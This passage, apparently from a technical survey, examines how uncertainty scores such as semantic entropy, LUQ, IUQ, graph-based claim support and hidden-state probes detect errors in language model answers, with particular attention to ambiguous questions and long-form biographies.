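| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
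| Plain entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value when questions had several right answers. This is a serious decline, but the results were still much better than the near-random ones on MAQA*. Grouping answers by meaning gave almost no advantage over plain entropy in any column. It cannot help when the right answers differ in meaning, as "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" do.

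Asking for all the right answers at once removes one reason for the samples to differ. A model that knows the three judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* can list the same three every time. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) tested models on 2,042 questions of this type, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Agreement between five responses still predicted which answers were right. Entropy, measured at the first token of each listed answer, also remained useful. On general knowledge, its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64 for a Qwen model but stayed at 0.69 for a Mistral model. Asking for every answer works only if the list is reasonably short.

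### Questions with more than one reading

Pac-Man has 256 levels in total, but the difficulty stops rising after level 21, so "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers. If the user would be happy with either, a high uncertainty score is a false alarm. But if the user had one reading in mind, the answer may well be wrong for them, and a warning is justified even though the model gets both facts right.

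In practice, the score is often too low for ambiguous questions. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading, which they answered consistently. Uncertainty scores for these questions were therefore lower than for clear questions that the models answered wrongly. An ambiguous question can cause a false alarm if the sampled answers follow different readings, or a missed warning if they all follow the same one.

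One possible correction is to predict whether a question is ambiguous and interpret the score accordingly. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one small network to estimate the chance of error on ambiguous questions and another to do so on clear ones. They weighted the two estimates by the predicted probability that the question is ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

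The gain may not come mainly from ambiguity. Replacing the predictions with the true ambiguity labels gave ratios of only 0.471 and 0.673, even though the predictions were far from accurate (AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.62). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. But for another uncertainty measure on TriviaQA, the predictions raised the ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, while the true labels slightly lowered it. The network that predicts ambiguity has probably also learned something about which answers are wrong. When the program already used all six uncertainty measures in the study, adding the predictions in this way gained less than 0.02 on either dataset.

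### Asking the user what they meant

Asking the user a clarifying question deals with ambiguity more directly. Once the user has said which meaning they intended, the original question usually has one right answer, and high entropy is again a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. But the system first has to detect that clarification is needed.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) proposes sampling readings of the question without generating answers. A model lists possible clarifications, such as whether "When did the series The Office end?" refers to the American or the British version. The program groups clarifications that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. In one variant, a model also estimates how likely each reading is, so unlikely readings count for less.

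Nahum and colleagues argue that a model's answers can hide ambiguity. For example, a model that knows only one version of the series may give the same date for both versions. Answers can also make a clear question look ambiguous, because the model may answer two phrasings of the same reading differently. They tested three models on ordinary questions, questions about images, and requests to turn a sentence into a database query. Their best method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that also generates answers, and used between one twenty-sixth and one quarter as many output tokens.

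The saving is more impressive than the accuracy. The method's AUROC was only 0.633, so a system using it would often ask users to clarify questions that were already clear. On ordinary text questions, the two approaches were nearly tied, at 0.670 and 0.667. When Nahum and colleagues used the scores to decide when to ask the user, their method gave the most accurate answers by a modest margin.

Even a perfect ambiguity detector wouldn't show whether the model can answer each reading of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can answer for both films should ask which one the user means, but a model that can answer only for the later film doesn't have two answers to choose between.

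CircleClar first asks the model several times for all plausible answers. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, then answers the new question several times. CircleClar keeps the candidate if the model gives that answer often enough. In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the answers CircleClar kept were a closer match to the set of valid answers the model knew than those from the alternative methods. The number of answers kept can guide the choice between answering, asking and abstaining.

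This check also depends on agreement, so it can miss an error that the model makes consistently, such as naming the wrong actor for the 1967 film. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, a user who meant the earlier one will get Johansson's name without a warning.

Asking the user to clarify doesn't help when a clear question has several right answers. A user who asks for one renewable energy source has nothing to clarify, and the model can name any one.

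### Repeating the question with earlier answers in the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yadkori and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without involving the user. They add the model's earlier answers to the prompt and ask the question again. They reason that these answers should not affect the next one if the model has learned several right answers, but will influence it if the model is guessing.

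The score is the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how well one predicts the next. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. The score is zero if the second answer is independent of the first, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the second always copies the first. It is also 0.69 if the model always switches to the other answer. A model that has just named heat as part of the fire triangle might well name fuel next to avoid repeating itself, which would raise the score and wrongly suggest that the model doesn't know the answer.

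The method did poorly in both independent tests. Tomov and colleagues measured a concordance of 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*, about the same as for semantic entropy. They consider the method's assumptions about model behaviour unrealistic. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.014 on AmbigQA for Qwen3-14B, almost the same as withholding answers at random.

### Requests with no reference answer

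Some requests call for varied answers. If a user asks for a name for a café and ten samples give ten different names, the discrete score is at its maximum even though nothing is wrong. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the BBC, aims to increase semantic entropy in such cases. The model first writes a plan of a few keywords at a high temperature, which makes the ideas vary, and then writes the response at a lower temperature, which keeps it coherent.

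The researchers tested this on chat and on reader comments about news articles. They measured variety with a version of semantic entropy in which a prompt for each task defines what the judge should count as similar. They measured quality with a model trained on human preferences for chat and a coherence score for the comments. In both tests, their method gave more variety at similar quality. High entropy is therefore a poor indicator of quality in this kind of text.

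Fiction, jokes, suggested names and lists of ideas have no reference answer, nor does advice that depends on what a person values or a question on which informed people disagree. One of the datasets that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used includes the question "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" and accepts both yes and no. Any answer to such a question counts as correct, so an uncertainty score has no errors to predict.

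"Reliable" has to mean something else for these requests. A poem can be called reliable if it keeps to the form and subject the user asked for. Advice is reliable if its facts are right, it fits the circumstances the user described, and a competent adviser would consider it reasonable. On a disputed question, a reliable response accurately reports the main positions and the evidence for them. If the samples recommend different but reasonable options, such as different painkillers, the system could show the user several of them instead of a warning. Disagreement about facts within the advice, such as the maximum dose of the same painkiller, is still a reason for concern.

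## Why does the score break down on long answers?

Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same cluster only if each implies everything in the other. Long answers rarely pass this test. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and each has a 95% chance of recurring unchanged in a second sample. If the claims vary independently, the two samples agree on every claim 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. With 50 claims, this falls to 8%.

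Long answers also differ when nothing in them is wrong. If a model that makes no mistakes knows 20 facts about a person and picks ten at random for a short biography, it can choose them in 184,756 ways, so a second sample is very unlikely to contain the same ten. The two samples share five facts on average and never contradict each other, but they count as different answers. Ten samples will almost certainly form ten clusters, which gives the maximum discrete score of ln 10, or 2.30, the same score as a model that makes up a different life story each time.

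Merging answers when only one entails the other doesn't help with long answers, though it would have fixed the BSkyB example. If two answers each give ten facts and the sets differ, neither contains all the facts in the other, so neither entails the other.

The score starts to break down on answers much shorter than a page. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's answers to SQuAD questions formed more clusters the longer they were, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The model's answers averaged about four words across five question sets. Hard questions may produce answers that are both longer and more varied, so length may not be the only cause.

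### Partial agreement, order and omissions

The equivalence test gives only a yes or a no, so two answers that agree on 19 of 20 claims are treated the same as two that agree on none. Some mismatches come from the model's choice of what to write about. When Farquhar and colleagues regenerated single sentences of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. They concluded that the model was unsure about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves. In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Tell me about Einstein", which one sample may answer with his academic work and another with his personal life. They found that uncertainty scores generally tracked accuracy better when the prompt specified what to cover, such as birth first and then education.

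Two answers that give the same information in a different order can fail the entailment test, even though "A and B" implies "B and A". *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate accounts of what happens when ice is heated. The fault is in the software that judges entailment, not in the definition of semantic entropy.

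Omissions cause false disagreement even when the entailment classifier is perfect. If one biography mentions a marriage and another doesn't, the second neither supports nor contradicts the first on that point, so the classifier should label the relation neutral. But bidirectional entailment separates the two biographies just as it would if they gave different birth years.

### Classifiers and probabilities on long texts

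Small entailment classifiers are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences, and their judgments may be less reliable on whole pages. They can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so Luo and colleagues cut the longer text into overlapping chunks and keep the chunk that best supports the sentence in question. This gives the classifier more chances to find support that isn't there. If it wrongly finds support in 5% of irrelevant chunks, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in about 40% of cases with ten irrelevant chunks.

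Token probabilities distort the score in another way. An answer's probability shrinks with its length, so longer samples get less weight, which can make semantic entropy too low. Suppose two samples differ in meaning, one has 300 tokens and the other 400, and every token has a probability of 0.97. Without length normalisation, the shorter sample gets 95% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.18 instead of 0.69. Normalisation fixes this case, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) calls it only a partial remedy because the normalised scores still match text quality poorly.

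*ActMap* (2026) reports that semantic entropy performed at chance in detecting unfaithful summaries of news articles, and attributes this to clustering whole responses. The labels may also be part of the problem, because a summary that is well supported apart from one clause is hard to label as right or wrong. The other methods that needed no training were barely better than chance, which fits this explanation.

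### Comparing answers sentence by sentence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, made an early attempt to fix this while keeping one score per answer. Their program splits each sampled answer into sentences and uses an entailment classifier to check each sentence against every other sample. The classifier produces a raw score for entailment, lₑ, and one for contradiction, l_c, which give the degree of support:

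P = e^(lₑ) / (e^(lₑ) + e^(l_c))

The confidence in an answer is the average support for its sentences, so an answer that partly agrees with the others now gets partial credit. If its four sentences have support of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.7. LUQ's uncertainty score is one minus the average confidence over all the samples.

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier methods rate long answers as too similar, whereas the arithmetic above suggests they rate them as too different. Both can happen, depending on the measure. Two biographies of one person share a topic and many words, so a measure based on degrees of similarity will rate nearly every pair as close. A strict equivalence test will instead separate nearly every pair. Either way, accurate and inaccurate answers get much the same score.

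To test the score, Zhang and colleagues asked six models for biographies and measured accuracy with FActScore, a program that splits a text into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Since few long answers are entirely right, they calculated the correlation between uncertainty and this share. The correlation would be −1 if accuracy fell in a straight line as uncertainty rose, and 0 if there were no linear relation.

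LUQ's correlations ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the three open models where semantic entropy could also be computed, the correlations were −0.72 to −0.78 for LUQ, −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy, −0.32 to −0.44 for plain entropy over strings, and −0.20 to −0.26 for a simple count of the clusters. Semantic entropy was worse than LUQ but still useful, and its advantage over string entropy suggests that the grouping still carried some information.

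The weak result for GPT-4 matters because current models are stronger. GPT-4 declined about 13% of the requests, and 81% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were correct. Most of its answers had similar accuracy and low uncertainty, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

### What to do with neutral sentences

LUQ's formula leaves out the classifier's neutral score. Suppose another sample doesn't mention a fact, and the classifier gives raw scores of 5 for neutral, −1 for entailment and −3 for contradiction. These scores correspond to a 99.7% probability that the relation is neutral. The formula compares only the other two scores, which share the remaining 0.3%, and gives a support of 0.88. If those two scores were swapped, the support would be 0.12.

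Luo and colleagues found that 40% to 70% of sentences were neutral. Their method, AGSC, compares the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction for each neutral sentence. If the two averages differ by more than 0.1, AGSC splits the sentence into separate facts and scores those. Otherwise it skips the sentence as irrelevant. AGSC took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence.

In tests of three models, AGSC's correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.34 to −0.71 on biographies and from −0.18 to −0.37 on LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics. LUQ's correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.55 on biographies and from −0.04 to −0.20 on LongFact.

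One reason to treat these results with caution is that AGSC's topic weights cancel out in the published formula. The method groups sentences by topic, supposedly so that minor topics count for less. Suppose three sentences on one topic have an average uncertainty of 0.2 and one sentence on another has 0.8. Weighting the topics by size gives ¾ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.35, which is just the average over the four sentences. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the topics weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.37 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1-mini. Either their program doesn't follow the published formula or the comparison changed more than the weights.

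The figures for the older methods are also odd. Wherever the paper gives a correlation for semantic entropy, it is three quarters of LUQ's, to within rounding. The correlation for a measure of word overlap is always four fifths of LUQ's. Separate measurements on different models and questions are unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so these figures are poor evidence of how semantic entropy performs on long answers.

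### A comparison on newer models

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They asked five models for 500 biographies each, with ten extra samples per request. The table shows how well four confidence scores correlated with accuracy. The correlations are positive because these scores measure confidence instead of uncertainty.

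| Model | Semantic entropy (reversed) | LUQ, by sentence | BERTScore, whole answer | Entailment, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

LUQ's advantage over semantic entropy nearly disappeared for four of the five models. BERTScore did better than LUQ for all five, though only slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, so partial agreement raises the score and token order has little effect. The score in the last column averages the support for each separate claim in an answer and counts a neutral verdict as a lack of support. It did best for all five models, though BERTScore came within 0.01 of it for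 two.

Not every set of samples reached the ceiling. If they all had, semantic entropy would have been constant and its correlation with accuracy undefined, but the correlations were 0.31 to 0.47. Some samples may really have matched in meaning, for instance if a model kept replying that it knew nothing about the person. The classifier may also have merged biographies that a careful reader would keep apart.

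Length-normalised token probability was much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Biographies also seem to be a favourable test. On 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, the best correlation for each model was between 0.37 and 0.62, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies. Many of the sentence-based scores had no correlation or a negative one on these requests.

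Samples can also agree when the answer is wrong. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Each sentence has to fit the ones before it, so the claims do not vary independently, although the opening calculation assumed they did. The sampled biographies were very similar, so comparing them as wholes or sentence by sentence would have made the answer look reliable. But the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession on its own.

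### One score for a whole page

Even an accurate score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentences to doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of the claims in its biographies right, which leaves about seven wrong claims in a typical answer of about 25. A reader who knew the exact percentage would still have to check every claim to find the wrong ones.

Averaging also hides isolated errors. If 24 claims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.10, the average is 0.916. An answer with 25 claims at 0.916 each gets the same score, but only the first answer has an obvious claim to check. Bouchard and colleagues tried using the lowest confidence in the answer instead of the average, which weakened the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They note that the lowest confidence may still be the better choice where a single unsupported claim could do serious harm.

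One answer can also contain different kinds of error. *DECK* (2026) describes a biography that repeats a common misconception and also makes up obscure dates. The dates change from sample to sample and raise the uncertainty score, while the misconception stays the same and lowers it. *U-Lens* (2026) says that errors in long answers are spread over many facts, which makes the uncertainty hard for users to handle.

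### Long answers with one checkable result

Length is much less of a problem if each answer ends in a single result that a program can extract, because the program can compare those results and ignore the rest of the text. Müller and colleagues found that agreement between results was well calibrated in tests that included graduate-level questions, on which the reasoning models' responses averaged 4,194 tokens. Wei and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared the outputs of computer programs.

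*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that samples can reach the same answer through contradictory reasoning, and proposes a second check on the samples that gave the most common answer. A program splits each explanation into claims, lines up the claims of two explanations in order, and measures how closely they match. This brings back some of the difficulty with long answers, because if two samples solve a problem by different valid methods, few of their steps will match and their reasoning will look unstable even though both are correct.

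## Can a long answer be checked claim by claim?

Long answers almost always differ somewhere, so a program can split an answer into claims and score each one rather than compare whole answers. The reader then learns which statements to doubt. But a claim taken from one answer has no resampled versions of its own, so the program has to find or create something to compare it with.

### Turning claims into questions

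Farquhar and colleagues work backwards from each claim to questions that it might answer. Their procedure for a paragraph has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph as separate sentences.
2. For each claim, a language model sees the text up to that point and writes three questions to which the claim could be the answer. The program runs this prompt twice, which gives six questions.
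3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

The questions keep the answers on one subject, whereas regenerating whole sentences did not. The prompt rules out yes-or-no questions. It also tells the question writer not to use facts from the claim, because a question that gave away the answer would get the same reply every time.

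Each question has four texts to compare, the claim and three answers. The entropy is zero if all four agree, 0.56 if one differs from the other three, 0.69 if they split two and two, and 1.39 if no two agree.

Including the claim in the entropy calculation matters when the model contradicts it consistently. Suppose the paragraph says a man is an architect, but the model answers "civil engineer" all three times. The entropy of the answers alone would be zero. Including the claim raises it to 0.56, so the contradiction affects the score. But if one of the three answers were "architect" and the other two "civil engineer", the entropy would be higher, at 0.69. A claim that every answer contradicts therefore scores as less doubtful than one that a third of the answers support.

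GPT-4, the model tested, often declined to answer these questions. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned that question the maximum entropy.

### The test on 21 biographies

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write one-paragraph biographies, averaging 442 characters, of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They checked all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 false.

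They compared semantic entropy with two other signals. For the first, they asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. For the second, a version of P(True), they showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers, asked it ten times whether the claim was true, and took the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either, though the paper's main text shows the values only in a bar chart. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of about 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because claims in the same biography are not independent.

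Semantic entropy gave the most accurate remaining claims until the system had rejected 20% of them, or 30 of the 150. From there on, P(True) was slightly better. A perfect ranking would have removed 30 false claims by that point, raising accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. P(True) does not save computation here, because it needs the same kind of regenerated answers and ten further replies.

### What 129 extra answers buy

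Each biography contained about seven claims. At 18 answers per claim, the procedure generates about 129 extra answers to check one short paragraph. It also needs one prompt to list the claims, about 14 to write the questions, and between 257 and 514 entailment checks, which took relatively little compute because a small classifier made them.

A biography with 25 claims would need 450 answers. Each prompt also repeats the text written so far, so doubling the length of the biography doubles the number of prompts and roughly doubles the length of each, and the model has to process about four times as much text.

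### Badly aimed questions and claims without context

Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions was the main source of errors in their procedure. The questions sometimes missed obvious parts of a claim, so the researchers ran the prompt twice.

A claim's average score alone doesn't show whether the program found an error or asked a poor question. Suppose the claim is "She studied law in Leiden from 1971", the year is invented, and only one of the six questions asks about it. If the answers to that question all differ and the other five questions get consistent answers, the average is 1.39/6, or 0.23. The average can also be 0.23 when the whole claim is true but one question is vague, such as "What did she do in the 1970s?", because the model can give three different correct answers.

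Splitting the text can cause errors too. "He received it twice" means nothing unless the reader knows who received what, and a sentence with two facts may become a single claim. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split in their small dataset. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that replaces pronouns with names and limits each claim to 15 words. Even so, a manual check of 50 examples suggested that extraction errors affected around a tenth of the claims.

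### Looking for a claim in other answers

A simpler approach is to ask for the whole biography again several times and see whether the other versions support the claim. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, does this for sentences. Like LUQ, it compares each sentence with every resampled passage and averages the results. Applied to claims, the score is

c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s),

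where s is the claim, y₁ to y_m are the other answers, and η is the probability that an answer entails the claim. If seven of ten other biographies clearly support a claim and three don't mention it, the score is about 0.7.

The SelfCheckGPT test data contain 1,908 sentences from 238 model-written passages in the style of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators found 27% of the sentences fully accurate. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on these passages and on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition maths problems. The detectors did well on the biographies, but on the maths problems they seemed good at finding wrong solutions and poor at recognising right ones.

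Part of that contrast comes from the measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. For a random ranking, this area is about equal to the proportion of items that are of the kind being sought. Since 86% of the solutions contained errors, a random ranking would score about 0.86 for finding wrong solutions and 0.14 for finding right ones. Muhammed and colleagues therefore advise comparing methods with one another instead of reading the values on their own.

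Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, use more of the information in the samples. Their program splits every sampled answer into claims, merges the duplicates, and links each claim to all the answers that support it. A claim's number of links is the number of samples that support it. Their preferred score, closeness centrality, also depends on the claim's distance from every other claim and answer in the network, counting each link as one step. The score is the smallest possible total distance divided by the actual total.

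Suppose biographies A and B share one claim, B and C share another, and B and C each contain one further claim that appears in no other biography. The distances from B's extra claim to all the other claims and biographies add up to 15 steps, and those from C's add up to 19. Dividing the smallest possible total, 9, by these sums gives scores of 0.60 and 0.47. B's extra claim scores higher because B shares more claims with the other biographies. This is reasonable if answers that agree on some facts tend to be right about others, but it can mislead when several answers share a false story.

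Jiang and colleagues report that closeness centrality clearly outperformed the earlier methods they tested. In later comparisons, it had little or no advantage over the simple count. Bouchard and colleagues compared a version of the count that uses entailment probabilities with two designs that also split the other answers into claims, and with the question-based approach, including semantic entropy. The count did as well as these more complex methods or better. They also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

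This counts against the question-based procedure, which requires many short answers without a clear gain in accuracy. With ten extra biographies, the simple method would need only about 71 entailment checks for a seven-claim paragraph, though each check is harder because it compares a claim with a full text.

### When an early mistake shapes the rest

Comparing whole biographies has a weakness, because they may all build on the same early mistake. Questions can partly fix this. Fan and colleagues give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing-car designer. Llama 3.3 70B called him an Irish architect, then made up a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false, but the claim that he was an architect had a support of 0.60 because three of the model's five biographies included it.

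Farquhar and colleagues' procedure might not have exposed the false story, because each question's prompt includes the text so far. This preserves the context, but it also means that every later prompt contains the claim that Byrne is an architect. Fan and colleagues' method, IUQ, leaves the biography out of the prompt. When the question was Byrne's profession, Llama's answer was architect once and civil engineer twice.

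IUQ then has the model estimate how far each answer contradicts the claim and the claims before it. For the claim about his profession, the estimates were 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a "faithfulness" of 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. This low score reduces confidence in the claim. It also reduces confidence in the claims that follow, because the model wrote them after the mistake, but the effect shrinks with distance.

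The published formula for combining the two signals seems to contain a mistake. It defines uncertainty as support multiplied by the penalty for unfaithfulness, so given the same penalty, a claim that few samples support would be rated less uncertain than one they all support. In the worked example, low faithfulness instead reduces the value of the support, which makes more sense.

Fan and colleagues tested six models with five samples per request, on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact questions. The table shows how well the scores separated false claims from true ones, as AUROCs:

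| Score | Biographies, GPT-4o | Biographies, average | LongFact, GPT-4o | LongFact, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.732 | 0.833 | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.714 |
| Token entropy of answers about the claim | 0.617 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.600 |
| IUQ | 0.748 | 0.864 | 0.733 | 0.740 |

IUQ beats the simple share only slightly, by 0.03 on biographies and by less than 0.02 on LongFact. The method in the third row uses only the short answers and does much worse, but it also measures entropy over tokens instead of meanings.

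To check that the gain came from exposing early mistakes, Fan and colleagues compared the short answers with the later claims in the biography instead of the earlier ones. This raised the average on biographies from 0.833 to 0.846, about two fifths of the full gain, though it should not have helped if exposing early mistakes were the only cause. Contradictions between the short answers and the biography seem to be informative wherever they occur.

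IUQ uses 81% more tokens than the graph method, leaving out the step that checks claims against Wikipedia, which was only needed to grade the results. Fan and colleagues report an increase of 47% because their total for the graph method includes that step, which takes about 100,000 tokens per request. Even the simple share uses many tokens when a large model judges the support. Writing the five biographies took about 1,300 tokens, and checking all their claims against one another took about 136,000.

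None of these scores would have cast doubt on Byrne's profession if all five biographies and the direct answers had called him an architect.

### Flagging invented names during writing

A probe on the hidden states can score an answer while the model writes it, without resampling. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. Entities are easier to check this way than claims because they have clear boundaries in the text. A claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence.

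The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. It picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled them as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two groups as invented. For their two main models, they trained on about 25,000 answers. The probe computes a probability for each token,

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

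where hᵢ is the token's hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, and an average over the phrase would hide them.

A stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of added weights that change the model's hidden states. The adapters can also change the model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, an added penalty kept changes to the answers close to zero while the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

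Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
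| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the two sets of long factual answers, semantic entropy did no better than token entropy, which needs only one answer. The probes did much better than both, but they had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled answers, some to the same kinds of questions as in the LongFact and TriviaQA tests. Neither HealthBench nor MATH was in the training data, though, and the HealthBench result is encouraging because earlier accuracy probes often failed on unfamiliar questions. Probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long text.

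The labels are a weaker point. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities. In passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also labelled any name it couldn't verify as invented. A probe that had only learned to recognise obscure names would therefore score well, even where those names were real.

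The warnings a reader would get are also less reliable than the AUROCs suggest. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 20 are invented. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, or 8 entities, the better LongFact probe would catch about 14 of the invented ones and semantic entropy about 8. Obeso and colleagues consider even the probe's performance too low for practical use.

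Many false sentences contain only real entities. In "Einstein was born in Vienna", the person and the city are real, but the relation between them is wrong. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't target these errors directly.

Users without access to a model's internals could use a probe by running the finished text through a different, open model. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from models other than the one they were trained on, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the original model's text. So the probes detect something about the text itself, not only the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. They might catch some errors that a model makes consistently, though Obeso and colleagues didn't test those separately. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces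 the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection.

### Percentages for single claims

A ranking is enough to decide which claims to check first, but a reader may want the chance that each claim is true as a percentage. To estimate it, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues combine the share of samples that contain the claim with either the model's stated confidence or the claim's token probability. They choose the weights using practice questions. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best setting used only the share of samples and had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for rescaling the probability of the whole answer with one fitted parameter.

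But the AUROC of the claim scores was only 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the probability of the whole answer. Calibrated scores can still have a low AUROC. If 80% of all claims are right, a program that gives every claim a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in finding the wrong claims.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 0.412 because confidence was too low. The selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was only 0.2%, although the AUROC was below chance at 0.37. This is possible only if the grader marked nearly every answer right. Abbasli and colleagues instead blame misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample. Such misconceptions are a real danger, but the figures don't support this explanation, and the share of samples had no weight in the score in this test.

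The paper estimates that the method needs about six model calls per question: one to write the answer, one to list its claims and four to check them. This count leaves out the extra samples that the best GPT-4o result depended on.

### Four languages and one pass

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a test for methods fast enough to run on every answer. It has 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German, written by four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A program splits each answer into segments, starting a new one at punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "was", instead of asking a language model to list the claims. This takes 0.2% of the time needed to write the answers, but the segments often make no sense alone.

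All five signals in the comparison need only one answer. Claim-conditioned probability, which relies on an entailment classifier, had the best AUROC, 0.77, but took 124% as long as writing the answers. Plain token entropy reached 0.74 and took only 0.5% as long as writing them. The methods worked better in English than in the other languages, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to the entailment classifiers. This difference matters because the models made more mistakes in French and German, where 64% and 69% of answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 56% in English.

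The answers average only about 25 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't show how these signals perform on a full page. It is probably also easier than real use, because Dentan and colleagues kept only answers on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed about every claim. This removed 39% of the claims, including many of the ambiguous ones. Even so, the best method found only 48% of the false claims at a cut-off that also flagged 10% of the true ones. At a stricter cut-off, where 80% of its warnings were correct, it found less than a quarter of the false claims.

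## What is gained and lost when a system declines to answer?

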